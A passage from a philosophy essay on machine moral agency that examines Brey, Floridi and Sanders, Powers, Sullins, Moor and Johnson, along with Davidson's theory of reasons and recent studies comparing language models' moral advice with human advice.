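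Brey reserves "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. He thinks a concept is good if it draws attention to something important without hiding something else, and he doesn't claim that his definition captures the essence of agency. He worries that using "agent" more widely hides the difference between people and things. We can argue with a person who is about to do wrong, or appeal to her conscience, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

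Brey's paper is mostly about the view that even ordinary artefacts are moral agents. At the end, he objects that Floridi and Sanders leave responsibility out of moral agency, although philosophers have always tied the two closely together. If a machine could deliberate about morality without being responsible for its actions, he would call it a "quasi-moral agent". The pump wouldn't be even a quasi-moral agent, because multiplying a pain score is not moral deliberation.

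Brey's term "moral factor" covers potholes and spilled oil as well as software that changes its own behaviour. A hospital has good reason to treat these differently, so a defender of Floridi and Sanders could object that the term is too broad. But Brey could easily add a class of adaptive moral factors. The defender needs to show that a machine's ability to adapt makes the harm it causes a wrong that the machine itself did, and meeting the three criteria doesn't show this.

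Some strange candidates also meet these criteria. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that octopus tentacles do, as part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to people and other organisms. If a tentacle stung a swimmer, Floridi and Sanders's definition would seem to make the tentacle itself a moral agent, at least for an observer who recorded only the tentacle. Floridi and Sanders could recommend a level of abstraction that includes the whole animal, but they would have to explain why that level is right.

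Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have any genuine agency, partly because they work within objectives that someone else programmed. The pump fits this description, because its engineers gave it the objective of lowering pain scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people don't choose all their goals either; nobody chooses to want relief from pain. It seems to matter more whether the goal is a state of the agent that moves it to act, or only a purpose that other people have in using it.

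Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reach a conclusion close to Brey's. They accept that a program that removes racial or religious bias from lending has a moral role, but deny that this makes it a moral agent. They hold that an event is an action only if it comes from the agent's own mental states, and is otherwise mere behaviour. They argue that this requirement follows from the concept of an action and is not a prejudice in favour of human beings. Their argument is persuasive for beliefs and intentions, because it doesn't assume that only human beings could have them. It doesn't establish that an agent must also be conscious, which is part of the standard account they defend.

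### What Powers accepts and what he rejects

Powers thinks a moral agent needs intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, but not consciousness. He says he is convinced by Floridi's conclusion of "mind-less morality", though he does not reach it through Floridi's theory that everything that exists is an informational entity. He accepts that a computer that has never had an experience could be a moral agent, but rejects Floridi and Sanders's further claim that a computer without intentional states could be one too.

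By Powers's standard, the nurse's records aren't enough to determine whether the pump is a moral agent. That depends on whether it has states of its own that are about the patient, such as a representation of her as being in pain and an intention to relieve it, and whether those states caused it to give her 12 mg. A pump that adapted the same way without such states would not be an agent, however much harm it did. Since Powers doesn't require adaptability, a pump that had them could be a moral agent even if it never learned anything.

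Powers agrees with Floridi and Sanders that reading the program is the wrong way to look for an agent. He thinks searching for reasons among a computer's physical and electrical states is a mistake, like searching for a person's reasons among her neurons, because reasons belong to a different level of explanation. But in his view, an observer doesn't create a reason by deciding what to record.

Floridi has moved no closer to this. He regards AI as a radically new kind of agency that solves problems and has serious consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning", according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures.

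## The argument from resemblance to human moral agents

Floridi's artificial agents don't have to be anything like us. In the simulacrum argument, by contrast, everything depends on the likeness. Powers picked the word "simulacrum" because most writers on the subject still expected computers to remain inferior copies of adult human beings. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Adult human beings are moral agents because they are autonomous, act intentionally and take on responsibilities.
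2. Some computers have, or soon will have, capacities that resemble these.
3. Anything whose capacities resemble these closely enough is a moral agent.

The argument from resemblance improves on the domain argument, because autonomy, intention and responsibility plainly have something to do with moral agency. But resembling a moral agent does not make a computer one, just as looking like an apple does not make a wax apple edible.

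### Three questions about a robot

Sullins published the clearest version of the argument in 2006. He asks whether a robot is significantly autonomous, whether its behaviour is intentional, and whether it is in a position of responsibility. If the answer to all three is yes at a reasonable level of abstraction, he considers the robot a moral agent, even if it isn't a person.

Sullins calls a robot autonomous if nobody else directly controls it, and he says it has more agency the better it achieves its goals. He grants that this isn't enough for moral agency, because bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous too. The robot's behaviour is intentional, in his sense, if it is so complex that an observer has to explain it with everyday talk of meaning to help or harm. The actions only have to be "seemingly deliberate and calculated", because nobody could prove that even human beings have intentions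 in any stricter sense. Finally, the robot is in a position of responsibility if it fills a role that carries duties and an observer can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it believes it has them, though that belief can be "merely apparent".

An observer can therefore answer all three questions from how the robot looks. Even the test for autonomy is whether the robot "could be seen" as autonomous, rather than whether somebody is controlling it remotely.

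Right after allowing merely apparent beliefs, though, Sullins adds that these "beliefs, or programs" have to motivate the machine when it deals with moral problems. A merely apparent belief can't motivate anything. If a nurse only seems to believe that the fire alarm has rung, that belief can't be why she leaves the ward. Sullins could reply that the program does the motivating and observers merely call it a belief. But then it matters whether anything in the program amounts to the robot's own reason, and none of his three questions covers that.

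### The guide dog and the robot nurse

When someone uses a tool to hurt a person, we usually blame the user, not the tool. Sullins thinks this model is too simple and offers the guide dog as a counterexample. People have bred and trained dogs for human purposes for thousands of years, so he counts a guide dog as a technology. But when a dog leads a blind man safely across a road, we praise both the trainer and the dog.

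Sullins offers two justifications for praising the guide dog. The first is that anything that does its job well shares in the moral value of the job. By that standard a white cane deserves praise too, so the praise means rather little. The second is that dogs have wants, desires and a well-being of their own, which may give them some "meagre" moral responsibilities. This is more convincing, but only because it appeals to what is going on inside the dog, so it wouldn't apply to a robot that merely behaved like a guide dog. Sullins himself says that no robot of his day was as cognitively robust as a guide dog, although he thought some had more in common with one than with a hammer.

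His other example is a robot that cares for the elderly. He argues that a human nurse is a moral agent, so a machine that carries out the same duties will be one too if it passes his three tests and its programming is complex enough for it to understand its role. He admits that nobody was offering such a machine.

Suppose an old man refuses his pills, and the nurse comes back in twenty minutes, tries again with some jam, and then tells the doctor. She might do this because she is worried about him, or because an inspector is on the ward, and we would think differently of her in the two cases. If a robot did the same, there would be a third possibility, that it had no reason of its own. An observer could make sense of the behavior in all three cases by ascribing a belief in a duty of care, so the responsibility test doesn't distinguish them.

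Sullins is more cautious in practice than his definition might suggest. He warns against treating less capable machines as full moral agents, and says that most of the blame for what a police or military robot does belongs to its owners and operators, as it would with a guard dog. The roboticist Ronald Arkin still complained that Sullins's view needlessly complicates assigning responsibility. Sullins answered that machines will change, and that we should grant them the status of moral agents as soon as they deserve it.

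### Acting as if

Engineers have a good reason to care whether a machine resembles a moral agent, even if philosophers haven't settled whether it can be one. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) begin *Why Machine Ethics?* with driverless trains, which might one day have to choose between a track with five workers on it and a track with a child. They want such systems to act "as if they were moral agents" and postpone the question of whether a machine can be a genuine one. They disagree among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer would have a mind.

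In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen wrote that "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" for the practical side of designing artificial moral agents. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said the book was meant to address the very practical question of how to make the machines people were already building morally better. That policy is sensible for someone building a train to a deadline. It becomes the simulacrum argument only if someone moves from saying that a machine behaves as if it were a moral agent to saying that it is one.

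Powers responds that a computer would need intentional states of its own to behave equivalently to a human being. If he is right, equivalent behaviour would be excellent evidence of intentional states. But he doesn't argue for this claim, and today's language models give some reason to doubt it. Readers often prefer the models' moral advice to a person's, so either the models already have intentional states of their own or a machine can match a good deal of human behaviour without them.

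Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts machines into grades by how much they have in common with us:

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intends this | A digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into it | A cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals |
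| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information and works out what to do, even when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human being |

Moor recommends that engineers aim for explicit ethical agents, which would act from ethical principles and not merely in line with them. He thinks we may be able to understand such robots only by taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He says most of us already do this when we explain that a word processor changed a word because it believed we had misspelled it. He adds that we can talk this way without supposing that the word processor really believes anything.

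Moor lists intentionality among the features that only full ethical agents have. It is hard to see how a robot could act *from* a principle if none of its states were about anything. He compares ethics to chess to argue that consciousness and free will aren't necessary either. A chess program has neither, but it plays well because it takes in the right information and processes it properly. This works for chess because a good move is good no matter what made it. A shopkeeper who gives a child the right change only because a policeman is watching has also done the right thing, but we don't think he is honest. The comparison works better for Moor's example of a robot that hands out aid after a hurricane, because people who need water will mostly care whether it sends the trucks to the right place.

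Other writers object to calling the lower grades agents. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, criticize Moor for never defining a moral agent and say it is debatable whether even an autopilot is an agent. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker "agents" aren't agents. Powers's account doesn't fit the scale neatly, since a machine with intentionality but no consciousness could be a moral agent in his sense and still fall short of Moor's top grade.

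### A dilemma

Powers says we must "dispense with" the simulacrum view, because computers will be moral agents only if they have genuine intentional states of their own. His point works well as a dilemma, in which any machine that behaves much like a human moral agent either has intentional states that cause its behaviour or does not.

If the robot nurse represents the old man as ill, intends to help him, and fetches the doctor because of these states, then it has what Powers thinks matters, and its resemblance to a human nurse adds nothing. A creature from another planet that had the same states and acted on them would be just as much an agent, even if it looked and communicated nothing like a human.

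Now suppose the robot still fetches the doctor, but not for any reason of its own. It then lacks what makes the human nurse's act hers. A softer voice or a better sense of when to offer the jam would make the robot more like her, but would not give it a reason of its own to act.

A defender could deny that seeming to have a belief differs from having one. On this view, a machine has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by ascribing them to it. Powers rejects this because he wants the states to be the actual reasons for the behaviour. But even if the defender is right, the argument from resemblance still fails. The pattern in the machine's behaviour would make its beliefs real, whether or not human beings showed a similar pattern.

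Agency may also come in degrees, as both Sullins and Moor suggest. A machine with only a few crude intentional states could plausibly be a partial agent. But its partial agency would depend on having those states, so a machine with none wouldn't be even a partial agent, however well it imitated a human.

The dilemma also doesn't depend on Powers being right about which inner feature matters. Johnson thinks it is freedom, and other philosophers think it is consciousness. The same argument works with either. If the machine has the feature, likeness to human beings is redundant, and if it lacks the feature, likeness is insufficient. Only those who think moral agency requires no inner feature, as Floridi and Sanders do, can ignore the dilemma, and their view doesn't require the machine to resemble us.

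### The actor and the apologetic chatbot

Suppose an actor plays a lorry driver who has killed a boy and begs the boy's mother to forgive him. He weeps at the same time every night. The audience could not tell his remorse from the real thing, but they don't think he has repented. He hasn't killed anyone, and he weeps because he intends to play the scene well.

The actor is a moral agent, and the performance is his own action, but it is not the action it resembles. If he knocked down a cyclist on his way home on Tuesday, drove off, and meant every word of Wednesday's performance, the scene might look the same to the audience, but he would be saying his lines for a different reason.

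A chatbot is a harder case. Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that she can take her cello into the cabin, and she misses her flight. When she complains, it replies that it is deeply sorry, understands how upsetting this must be, and will be more careful in future. A human employee who said this would be admitting fault, expressing regret and making a sort of promise. The chatbot's words seem deliberate, and we naturally read them as a sign that it recognises a duty to the passenger. Sullins could reasonably object that this isn't the only way to make sense of them, since the developers may have trained the chatbot to answer complaints with apologies.

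The passenger could test this by complaining, falsely, that the chatbot also gave her the wrong gate number. If it apologises just as warmly, its apologies depend on complaints and not on mistakes. If it checks and politely tells her that the gate was right, it is at least sensitive to whether it made a mistake, but that wouldn't show that it regrets anything. We know what the actor is really doing because we know about theatres. The chatbot might have an intention to placate her, something like regret, or no intention of any kind, and the wording of its apology fits all three.

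### How human the models' moral judgments look

When Sullins and Moor wrote, the machines that were supposed to resemble human moral agents were mostly imaginary. Researchers can now measure the resemblance.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations written by people or by OpenAI's GPT-4, without telling them which was which. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, the participants rated GPT-4's reasoning as better than the people's on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When asked afterward which evaluations came from a computer, the participants did significantly better than chance.

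Allen and two co-authors proposed the test, in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator can pick it out more often than chance. GPT-4 failed by this criterion, possibly because its answers were too good. This is a problem for anyone who uses resemblance as the standard, because a machine could become less like us by reasoning better. Allen and his co-authors had recognized that being indistinguishable from a human might be too low a bar.

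The human competition in that study also wasn't very strong, since the answers came from university undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its writing style.

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The study had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. According to Scientific American, they judged GPT-4o's advice to be "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed. The researchers concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level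 expertise in moral reasoning. In a companion study, raters preferred the model's explanations to those of ordinary participants, though by small margins.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, another team addressed style directly by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate before it wrote its own replies to 20 dilemmas from the same column. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the judges included a panel of ethics experts, among them four pastors, and that people trusted the AI's guidance more as they saw more of it.

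These studies measure what readers think of a piece of writing. Others compare the verdicts themselves, where the resemblance is less consistent. In the Moral Machine experiment, people say whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers then calculate how much a feature, such as obeying the law, raises a character's chance of being spared, on a scale where 0.4 means 40 percentage points. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that the GPT-4o family came within 0.1 of people in the weight it gave to a character's gender and to the number of lives at stake. But most of these models favoured law-abiding characters by 0.8, against 0.4 for people, and humans over pets by 0.9, against 0.6. They gave less weight than people do to saving the young.

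Models even share some of our inconsistencies. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push him with their own hands, and *A moral Turing test* found the same effect in two versions of the older GPT-3.5. But PsyPost describes a study in which models exaggerated one human moral bias and showed a bias that people don't have when answering yes-or-no questions. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice can appear compelling without being sound.

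GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by now, and newer ones may well get higher ratings. Higher ratings would show that the advice had improved, but they would make little difference to the argument. These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including confessions, sermons and advice columns, so we should expect their moral judgments to sound human whether or not the models have reasons of their own.

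*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found, however, that people infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. The paper reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total.

### Moral competence and its facsimile

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* about what such results leave out. UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, explains their distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and is competent if it gives those answers because of morally relevant considerations. May says it is possible to perform well without understanding.

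One research team describes a "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Moral tests written for humans don't help much, because the questions, answers and commentary are probably in that data. The team therefore wants new questions designed to reveal when a model is only reproducing patterns, including one about artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

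They also want to change one detail at a time. In an example from UAB Reporter, it matters whether a lie to one's spouse is meant to protect a surprise party, but not whether it's told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its verdict when the purpose changes, but not when the day does. Wording shouldn't matter either, yet in one experiment models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

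Most existing tests weren't built to find this out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise them for relying on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, for checking verdicts more than reasoning, and for rarely testing whether a model notices when it needs more information. *Position* (2026) finds that benchmarks mainly assess whether models reproduce the distribution of human values, which is almost by definition a test of resemblance.

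Moor proposed measuring a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. He thought this would be more credible than comparing its decisions with ours, since human beings disagree, and that justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would establish its competence in the area. This seemed a demanding test in 2009, but language models now produce persuasive justifications easily, so passing it is weaker evidence of competence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes making the test harder by challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of moral reasoning should break down. It may, but models are also trained on many rebuttals, which they could imitate too. The same paper notes that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, though not well enough to confirm that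 a verdict rests on moral considerations.

Even moral competence in this sense isn't quite what Powers is looking for. A good smoke alarm goes off for smoke and ignores steam from the shower, so it responds to the relevant consideration and not to an irrelevant one, but nobody thinks it has a reason to wake the family. Haas and colleagues agree with Powers that a good answer isn't enough and that we need to know what produced it.

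### What we go by with other people

Defenders of the argument from resemblance can reply that we never observe anyone else's intentions, so when we treat a neighbour as a moral agent, we must be relying on her resemblance to ourselves. It therefore looks unfair to demand more from a machine.

The reply makes a claim about evidence, which is different from the claim in the simulacrum argument. Wet pavements are good evidence of rain, but they don't make it true that it rained, and someone with a hose can wet them on a dry day. Similarly, the neighbour's behaviour may be our best evidence that she has intentions, but the intentions are what make her an agent.

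John Danaher, who defends the use of behaviour as a test for moral patients, accepts this distinction. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, he separates the properties that make something a moral patient from the evidence that it has them, and says his theory is only about the evidence. His critics sometimes think he rejects the distinction. Practical Ethics' *Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs* (2023) quotes his earlier claim that "performative artifice" can be enough on its own to establish moral status, and objects that consciousness matters far more than behaviour. Danaher could agree that what ultimately matters is whether a robot feels anything, but he holds that if it consistently acts like a being that does, we are probably justified in believing that it does too.

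The philosopher Henry Shevlin objects that a crafty engineer could build a machine to meet whatever behavioural criteria we choose and do little else. Danaher replies that people can cheat any test for a mental state, including lie detectors and brain scans, and that the best we can do is insist on varied and demanding criteria. His reply is fair but incomplete, because language models came to sound like moral agents without anyone having to cheat. Their developers trained them on human writing and then rewarded the responses people liked, so sounding human was close to being the goal. An apology from a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of regret than the same apology from a neighbour, who didn't learn to apologise that way.

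### Likeness as a test for moral patients

Powers thinks resemblance might help us decide whether a computer is a moral patient. He imagines one that shows grief at the right moment, feels guilty when it should, worries about other people's happiness and perhaps contemplates dignity and trust. Such a machine might deserve a kind of moral respect. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, also connects moral agency with moral patiency. He argues that we begin to have obligations to a machine once it has what Wallach and Allen call functional morality, roughly the ability to assess and respond to moral challenges. This would be a strange threshold for anything except machines, since we have obligations to newborn babies, who can't do this.

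But Powers immediately gives a reason to distrust arguments from resemblance. People have used likeness to the "standard" moral patient as a pretext for discriminating against women and minorities. Similar comparisons have led some people to disregard the moral status of apes and other intelligent, social primates.

One response is that the harm came from making likeness a requirement. Danaher treats likeness to us only as sufficient for being a moral patient, so a creature that behaves nothing like us might still be one, and we would have to look for other grounds or remain agnostic. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* openly takes humanity as its standard because people agree more readily that human beings have rights than on why they have them. It argues that an AI with no relevant difference from a human being deserves the same moral consideration.

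This answers only part of Powers's worry. Women resembled the men who excluded them in every respect that mattered, but the men decided that other respects counted. If a test treats likeness as sufficient, someone still has to choose which likenesses count. If they choose fluent speech and well-timed sympathy, a chatbot will do better on the test than a chimpanzee.

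## Acting for reasons of one's own

A surgeon and a mugger can leave the same wound, but we judge them differently because of their reasons for using the knife. We would do so even if the mugger were more skilled with it. Powers bases his condition for moral agency on this ordinary interest in people's reasons. He draws this condition from four accounts of agency in the history of philosophy, and treats each as adding to the ones before it.

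### Four accounts of agency

On the causal account, an agent is whatever brings about an outcome, alone or with other causes. If a gas leak and a spark destroy a kitchen, and neither would have done so alone, both are causal agents of the explosion. Lawyers often have to establish this kind of agency, but it doesn't involve intention or blame.

For Aristotle, an agent also deliberates. She acts voluntarily, after thinking about what she can bring about by her own efforts, and she pays attention to the particular facts of her situation. A walker who wants to cross a frozen lake deliberates when she taps the ice, notices a crack and goes round by the shore.

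Kant adds a will that reason can govern, so the walker goes round by the shore even if she is cold and her friends are shouting at her to hurry up. Kant also thought this autonomy gives people dignity, but Powers doesn't apply that idea to computers. He keeps Kant's practice of judging an action by its maxim, the principle behind it. In modern terms, Powers says, a maxim is a complex of beliefs, desires, goals and plans.

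The American philosopher Donald Davidson supplied the modern version of the theory, in which an agent's beliefs and desires both explain and cause its actions. Powers calls the combined view "internalist". An agent's reasons may come from outside influences, but they must be the agent's own and must explain what it does.

### What Davidson means by a reason

Davidson's basic unit is the primary reason, which combines a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind (a "pro attitude") with a belief that this particular action is of that kind. In an example from Powers, Smith hugs Jones because he likes to appear warm and believes that a hug will make him appear so. The attitude can be a craving, a sense of duty or a passing whim as well as a considered opinion. Like Johnson, Powers adds that one of the agent's states must be an intending.

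A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) discusses Davidson's example of a man who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The man did only one thing when he flipped the switch. He lit the room intentionally, because he wanted light and knew the switch would provide it, but he didn't intentionally alert the burglar.

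Davidson's more disputed claim is that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt in hospital. He loves her, and he also wants to be in her will. Either attitude would make sense of the visit. If he went only because he wanted to be in her will, his love was a reason he had but not the reason he went. According to Speaks, Davidson's main argument is that nobody has a good alternative to reading this "because" as causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action says that the most important rival account starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's notion of practical knowledge, which is roughly the knowledge we have of what we are doing without having to watch ourselves do it.

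Powers sides with Davidson. Because nobody doubts that a computer's internal states cause what it does, this lets him concentrate on whether any of those states are reasons.

### The definition, and the killing of Jones

By Powers's definition, A is a moral agent if and only if A acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Taken literally, this would exclude a hermit who has never affected anybody, so it is better to read the definition as requiring only that A can act this way.

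It is also unclear whether A has to aim at the harm or benefit. Suppose a route-planning program has a real reason of its own to shorten journeys. It sends lorries down a lane where children play, and one lorry runs over a child. The program didn't aim to hurt anyone. But Powers says elsewhere that a computer's agency becomes moral agency when its reasons cause behaviour that has morally relevant effects. On that reading, the program is a moral agent even if it has no way of representing children.

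Powers applies the idea to a murder. Smith wants to kill Jones, believes the weapon is within reach, and knows roughly how hard he must hit. As he swings, he intends to bring the weapon down on Jones's head. These mental states cause the blow and explain it. If Smith had no wish to hurt Jones but tripped while carrying something heavy, Jones's injury might be identical, yet we would explain it quite differently. Powers thinks we would probably not regard Smith as acting as a moral agent in that case. He says "probably" because Smith may have been grossly careless in how he carried the object.

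Powers then imagines a computer that kills Jones and contains three representations. One places Jones at certain coordinates, one has the content "Jones is to be killed", and one is a command to use lethal force against him. They correspond roughly to Smith's belief, desire and intention. If they cause the computer to kill Jones in the course of its normal operation, Powers thinks it would be tempting to regard the whole computer as a moral agent.

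In another version, an electrical surge flips a series of gates, the tiny switches that carry out the computer's calculations, in a way the software doesn't control. The weapon still fires and kills Jones. The computer is like Smith when he trips. It may even contain an order to kill Jones, but the order doesn't cause the shot.

Powers also excludes killings that result from a bug, but this is too broad. A bug in the face recognition might make the computer mistake the postman for Jones and kill the wrong man. A short-sighted Smith might make the same mistake, and we would still think that he acted for a reason. A bug that fired the weapon regardless of what the computer represented would be more like the surge.

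The machine version assumes a lot. A programmer could store the sentence "Jones is to be killed" in a dishwasher without making the dishwasher want Jones dead. Powers needs a separate argument that a computer's states can be about Jones for the computer itself, not only for its programmers. Even if he has one, the computer wouldn't be acting for a reason just because those states caused the behaviour they would explain.

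### Right reasons, wrong route

Davidson himself produced the best-known counterexample. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought upsets him so much that his hands go weak and the rope slips through them. He didn't let go on purpose, even though the desire and belief that caused him to let go are the same ones that would have explained his doing it on purpose.

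Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci points out that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, and admitted that any attempt to give sufficient ones would run into this problem.

A computer can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a computer controls the pressure in a factory boiler. It represents the pressure as too high, has the goal of lowering it, and plans to open a relief valve in two minutes, once a technician has moved out of the way. The calculation overheats a chip, which short-circuits the valve, and the valve opens at once and scalds her. The computer planned to open the valve, and its goal, beliefs and plan caused the valve to open. Yet scalding the technician was no more its own action than the shot that followed the power surge.

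The computer's representations played no part in Jones's death during the power surge, but they did cause the injury in the factory. It therefore isn't enough for Powers to require that a computer's intentional states be "causally connected" to its behaviour. His remark about the "normal" operation of the software would help, because no engineer regards an overheating chip as normal operation. This works for a machine that has a specification. It works less well for people, since weak hands are a fairly normal effect of fear, and for a program that has learned its own way of doing things, since nobody has written down which internal route is normal.

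Speaks mentions a repair that doesn't need a specification. It separates basic actions, such as opening one's hand, from the things we do by means of them, such as dropping a rope. In a basic action, the agent's reasons must keep guiding the movement while it happens. If the man on the rope had found a foothold and shouted up, a climber letting go deliberately could have tightened his grip again, but the frightened climber could not have. Similarly, a computer carrying out its plan would have kept the valve shut while the technician stood there, whereas the short circuit would have opened it wherever she stood.

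When we do something by means of a basic action, the result also has to come about according to our plan. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man pulled the trigger on purpose, but the stampede was not part of his plan.

It is hard to say how far the result may depart from the plan. If the bullet had bounced off a lamp post and then hit the victim, most of us would probably still call it murder. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation in full, and *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that we do not need a general criterion. Powers can accept this, because the problem arises for people as much as for machines. He only has to add that the reasons must cause the action in the right way. But without a general criterion we have to judge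 case by case, and we have had more practice judging the actions of people than those of computers.

### Whether programmed reasons can be the machine's own

Suppose nothing overheats, and the boiler computer opens the valve as it planned. An engineer gave it the goal of lowering the pressure, so the reason for opening the valve was arguably hers. Davidson's theory is not much help here, because if a reason is just a belief and an attitude inside the agent, a hypnotist could plant one. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks the theory has made it difficult to understand how an agent's own reasons help explain what she does.

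Bringsjord's robot PERI holds on to a globe or drops it, depending on its program. Sullins explains that holding the globe represents a morally good act and dropping it a morally bad one. Bringsjord took the experiment to show that no robot can have a will of its own.

But PERI is a poor test of this, because it seems to have no reasons. Nothing in the description suggests that it favours good actions or believes that dropping the globe is bad. The globe is also only a symbol, so dropping it hurts nobody. PERI would not meet Powers's definition even if it had written its own program.

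A better test would be a robot that holds on to a baby because it wants her to be safe and believes a fall would hurt her. Anyone who knew its program could predict that it would never let go. But a mother's friends could predict the same of her, and she might truthfully say she couldn't do otherwise. We don't conclude that her reason for holding on is someone else's. Bringsjord could fairly reply that nobody wrote the mother's love into her so that she would hold the baby securely, but that reply is about design rather than predictability.

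### Designers and users

Johnson thinks design makes all the difference. Drawing on her earlier work with Powers, she sets out five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
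3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect beyond the agent.
5. The effect is on a patient that the agent can help or harm.

She grants that computers easily meet the last four. She thinks they fail the first because they have no mental states, or at least none like the free intending to act that set John apart from Jack.

When a computer does harm, Johnson therefore looks at its designer and its user as well. Her most demanding example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and puts a worm, a type of malicious software, into each one it finds. The program reports back to its user and learns from every attempt, so in time neither the user nor the designer knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson says their ignorance only means they have taken a risk with other people's property, and that when the program does damage, the designer,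 the program and the user "acted as one".

Johnson may well be right about the worm, but her argument does not rule out a computer that is a moral agent alongside its designer and its user. A soldier at a checkpoint also acts with others, since an officer posted him there, instructors trained him and a factory made his rifle. If he shoots a harmless driver, we can blame several of these people and still regard the shot as his own act. Johnson concludes that computers cannot be moral agents "by themselves", but in that sense hardly any soldier is a moral agent either.

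Other philosophers start from a similar view but argue that people and machines together form "hybrid agents", in which the machine carries some of the responsibility. Including a machine in a team does not settle whether the machine is itself an agent, however. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partially responsible either.

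Johnson's case therefore depends on what she says about freedom. If, as she says, we can't know whether anything in a computer is like human freedom, we have no good grounds for calling a computer free. But her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents doesn't follow.

### Values that someone else put there

In their earlier paper, Hakli and Mäkelä identify a weakness in many arguments against robot responsibility. When a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, a roboticist replies that the next generation will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible for what they do, because of how they acquired these capacities.

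They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works at philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly has brainwashers erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks it over. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way.

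In Mele's terms, Beth's new values are compelled, because she cannot get rid of them and had no part in arranging them. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. Even a robot that learns needs an initial objective, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its results). Without one it would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. Its engineers choose the objective, and the robot can't give it up. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to question it, abandons nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist.

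A new robot has no earlier values to erase, so its engineers don't wrong it in the way the dean wrongs Beth. To address such cases, Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unshakeable values already in place. He thinks these values would be compelled too.

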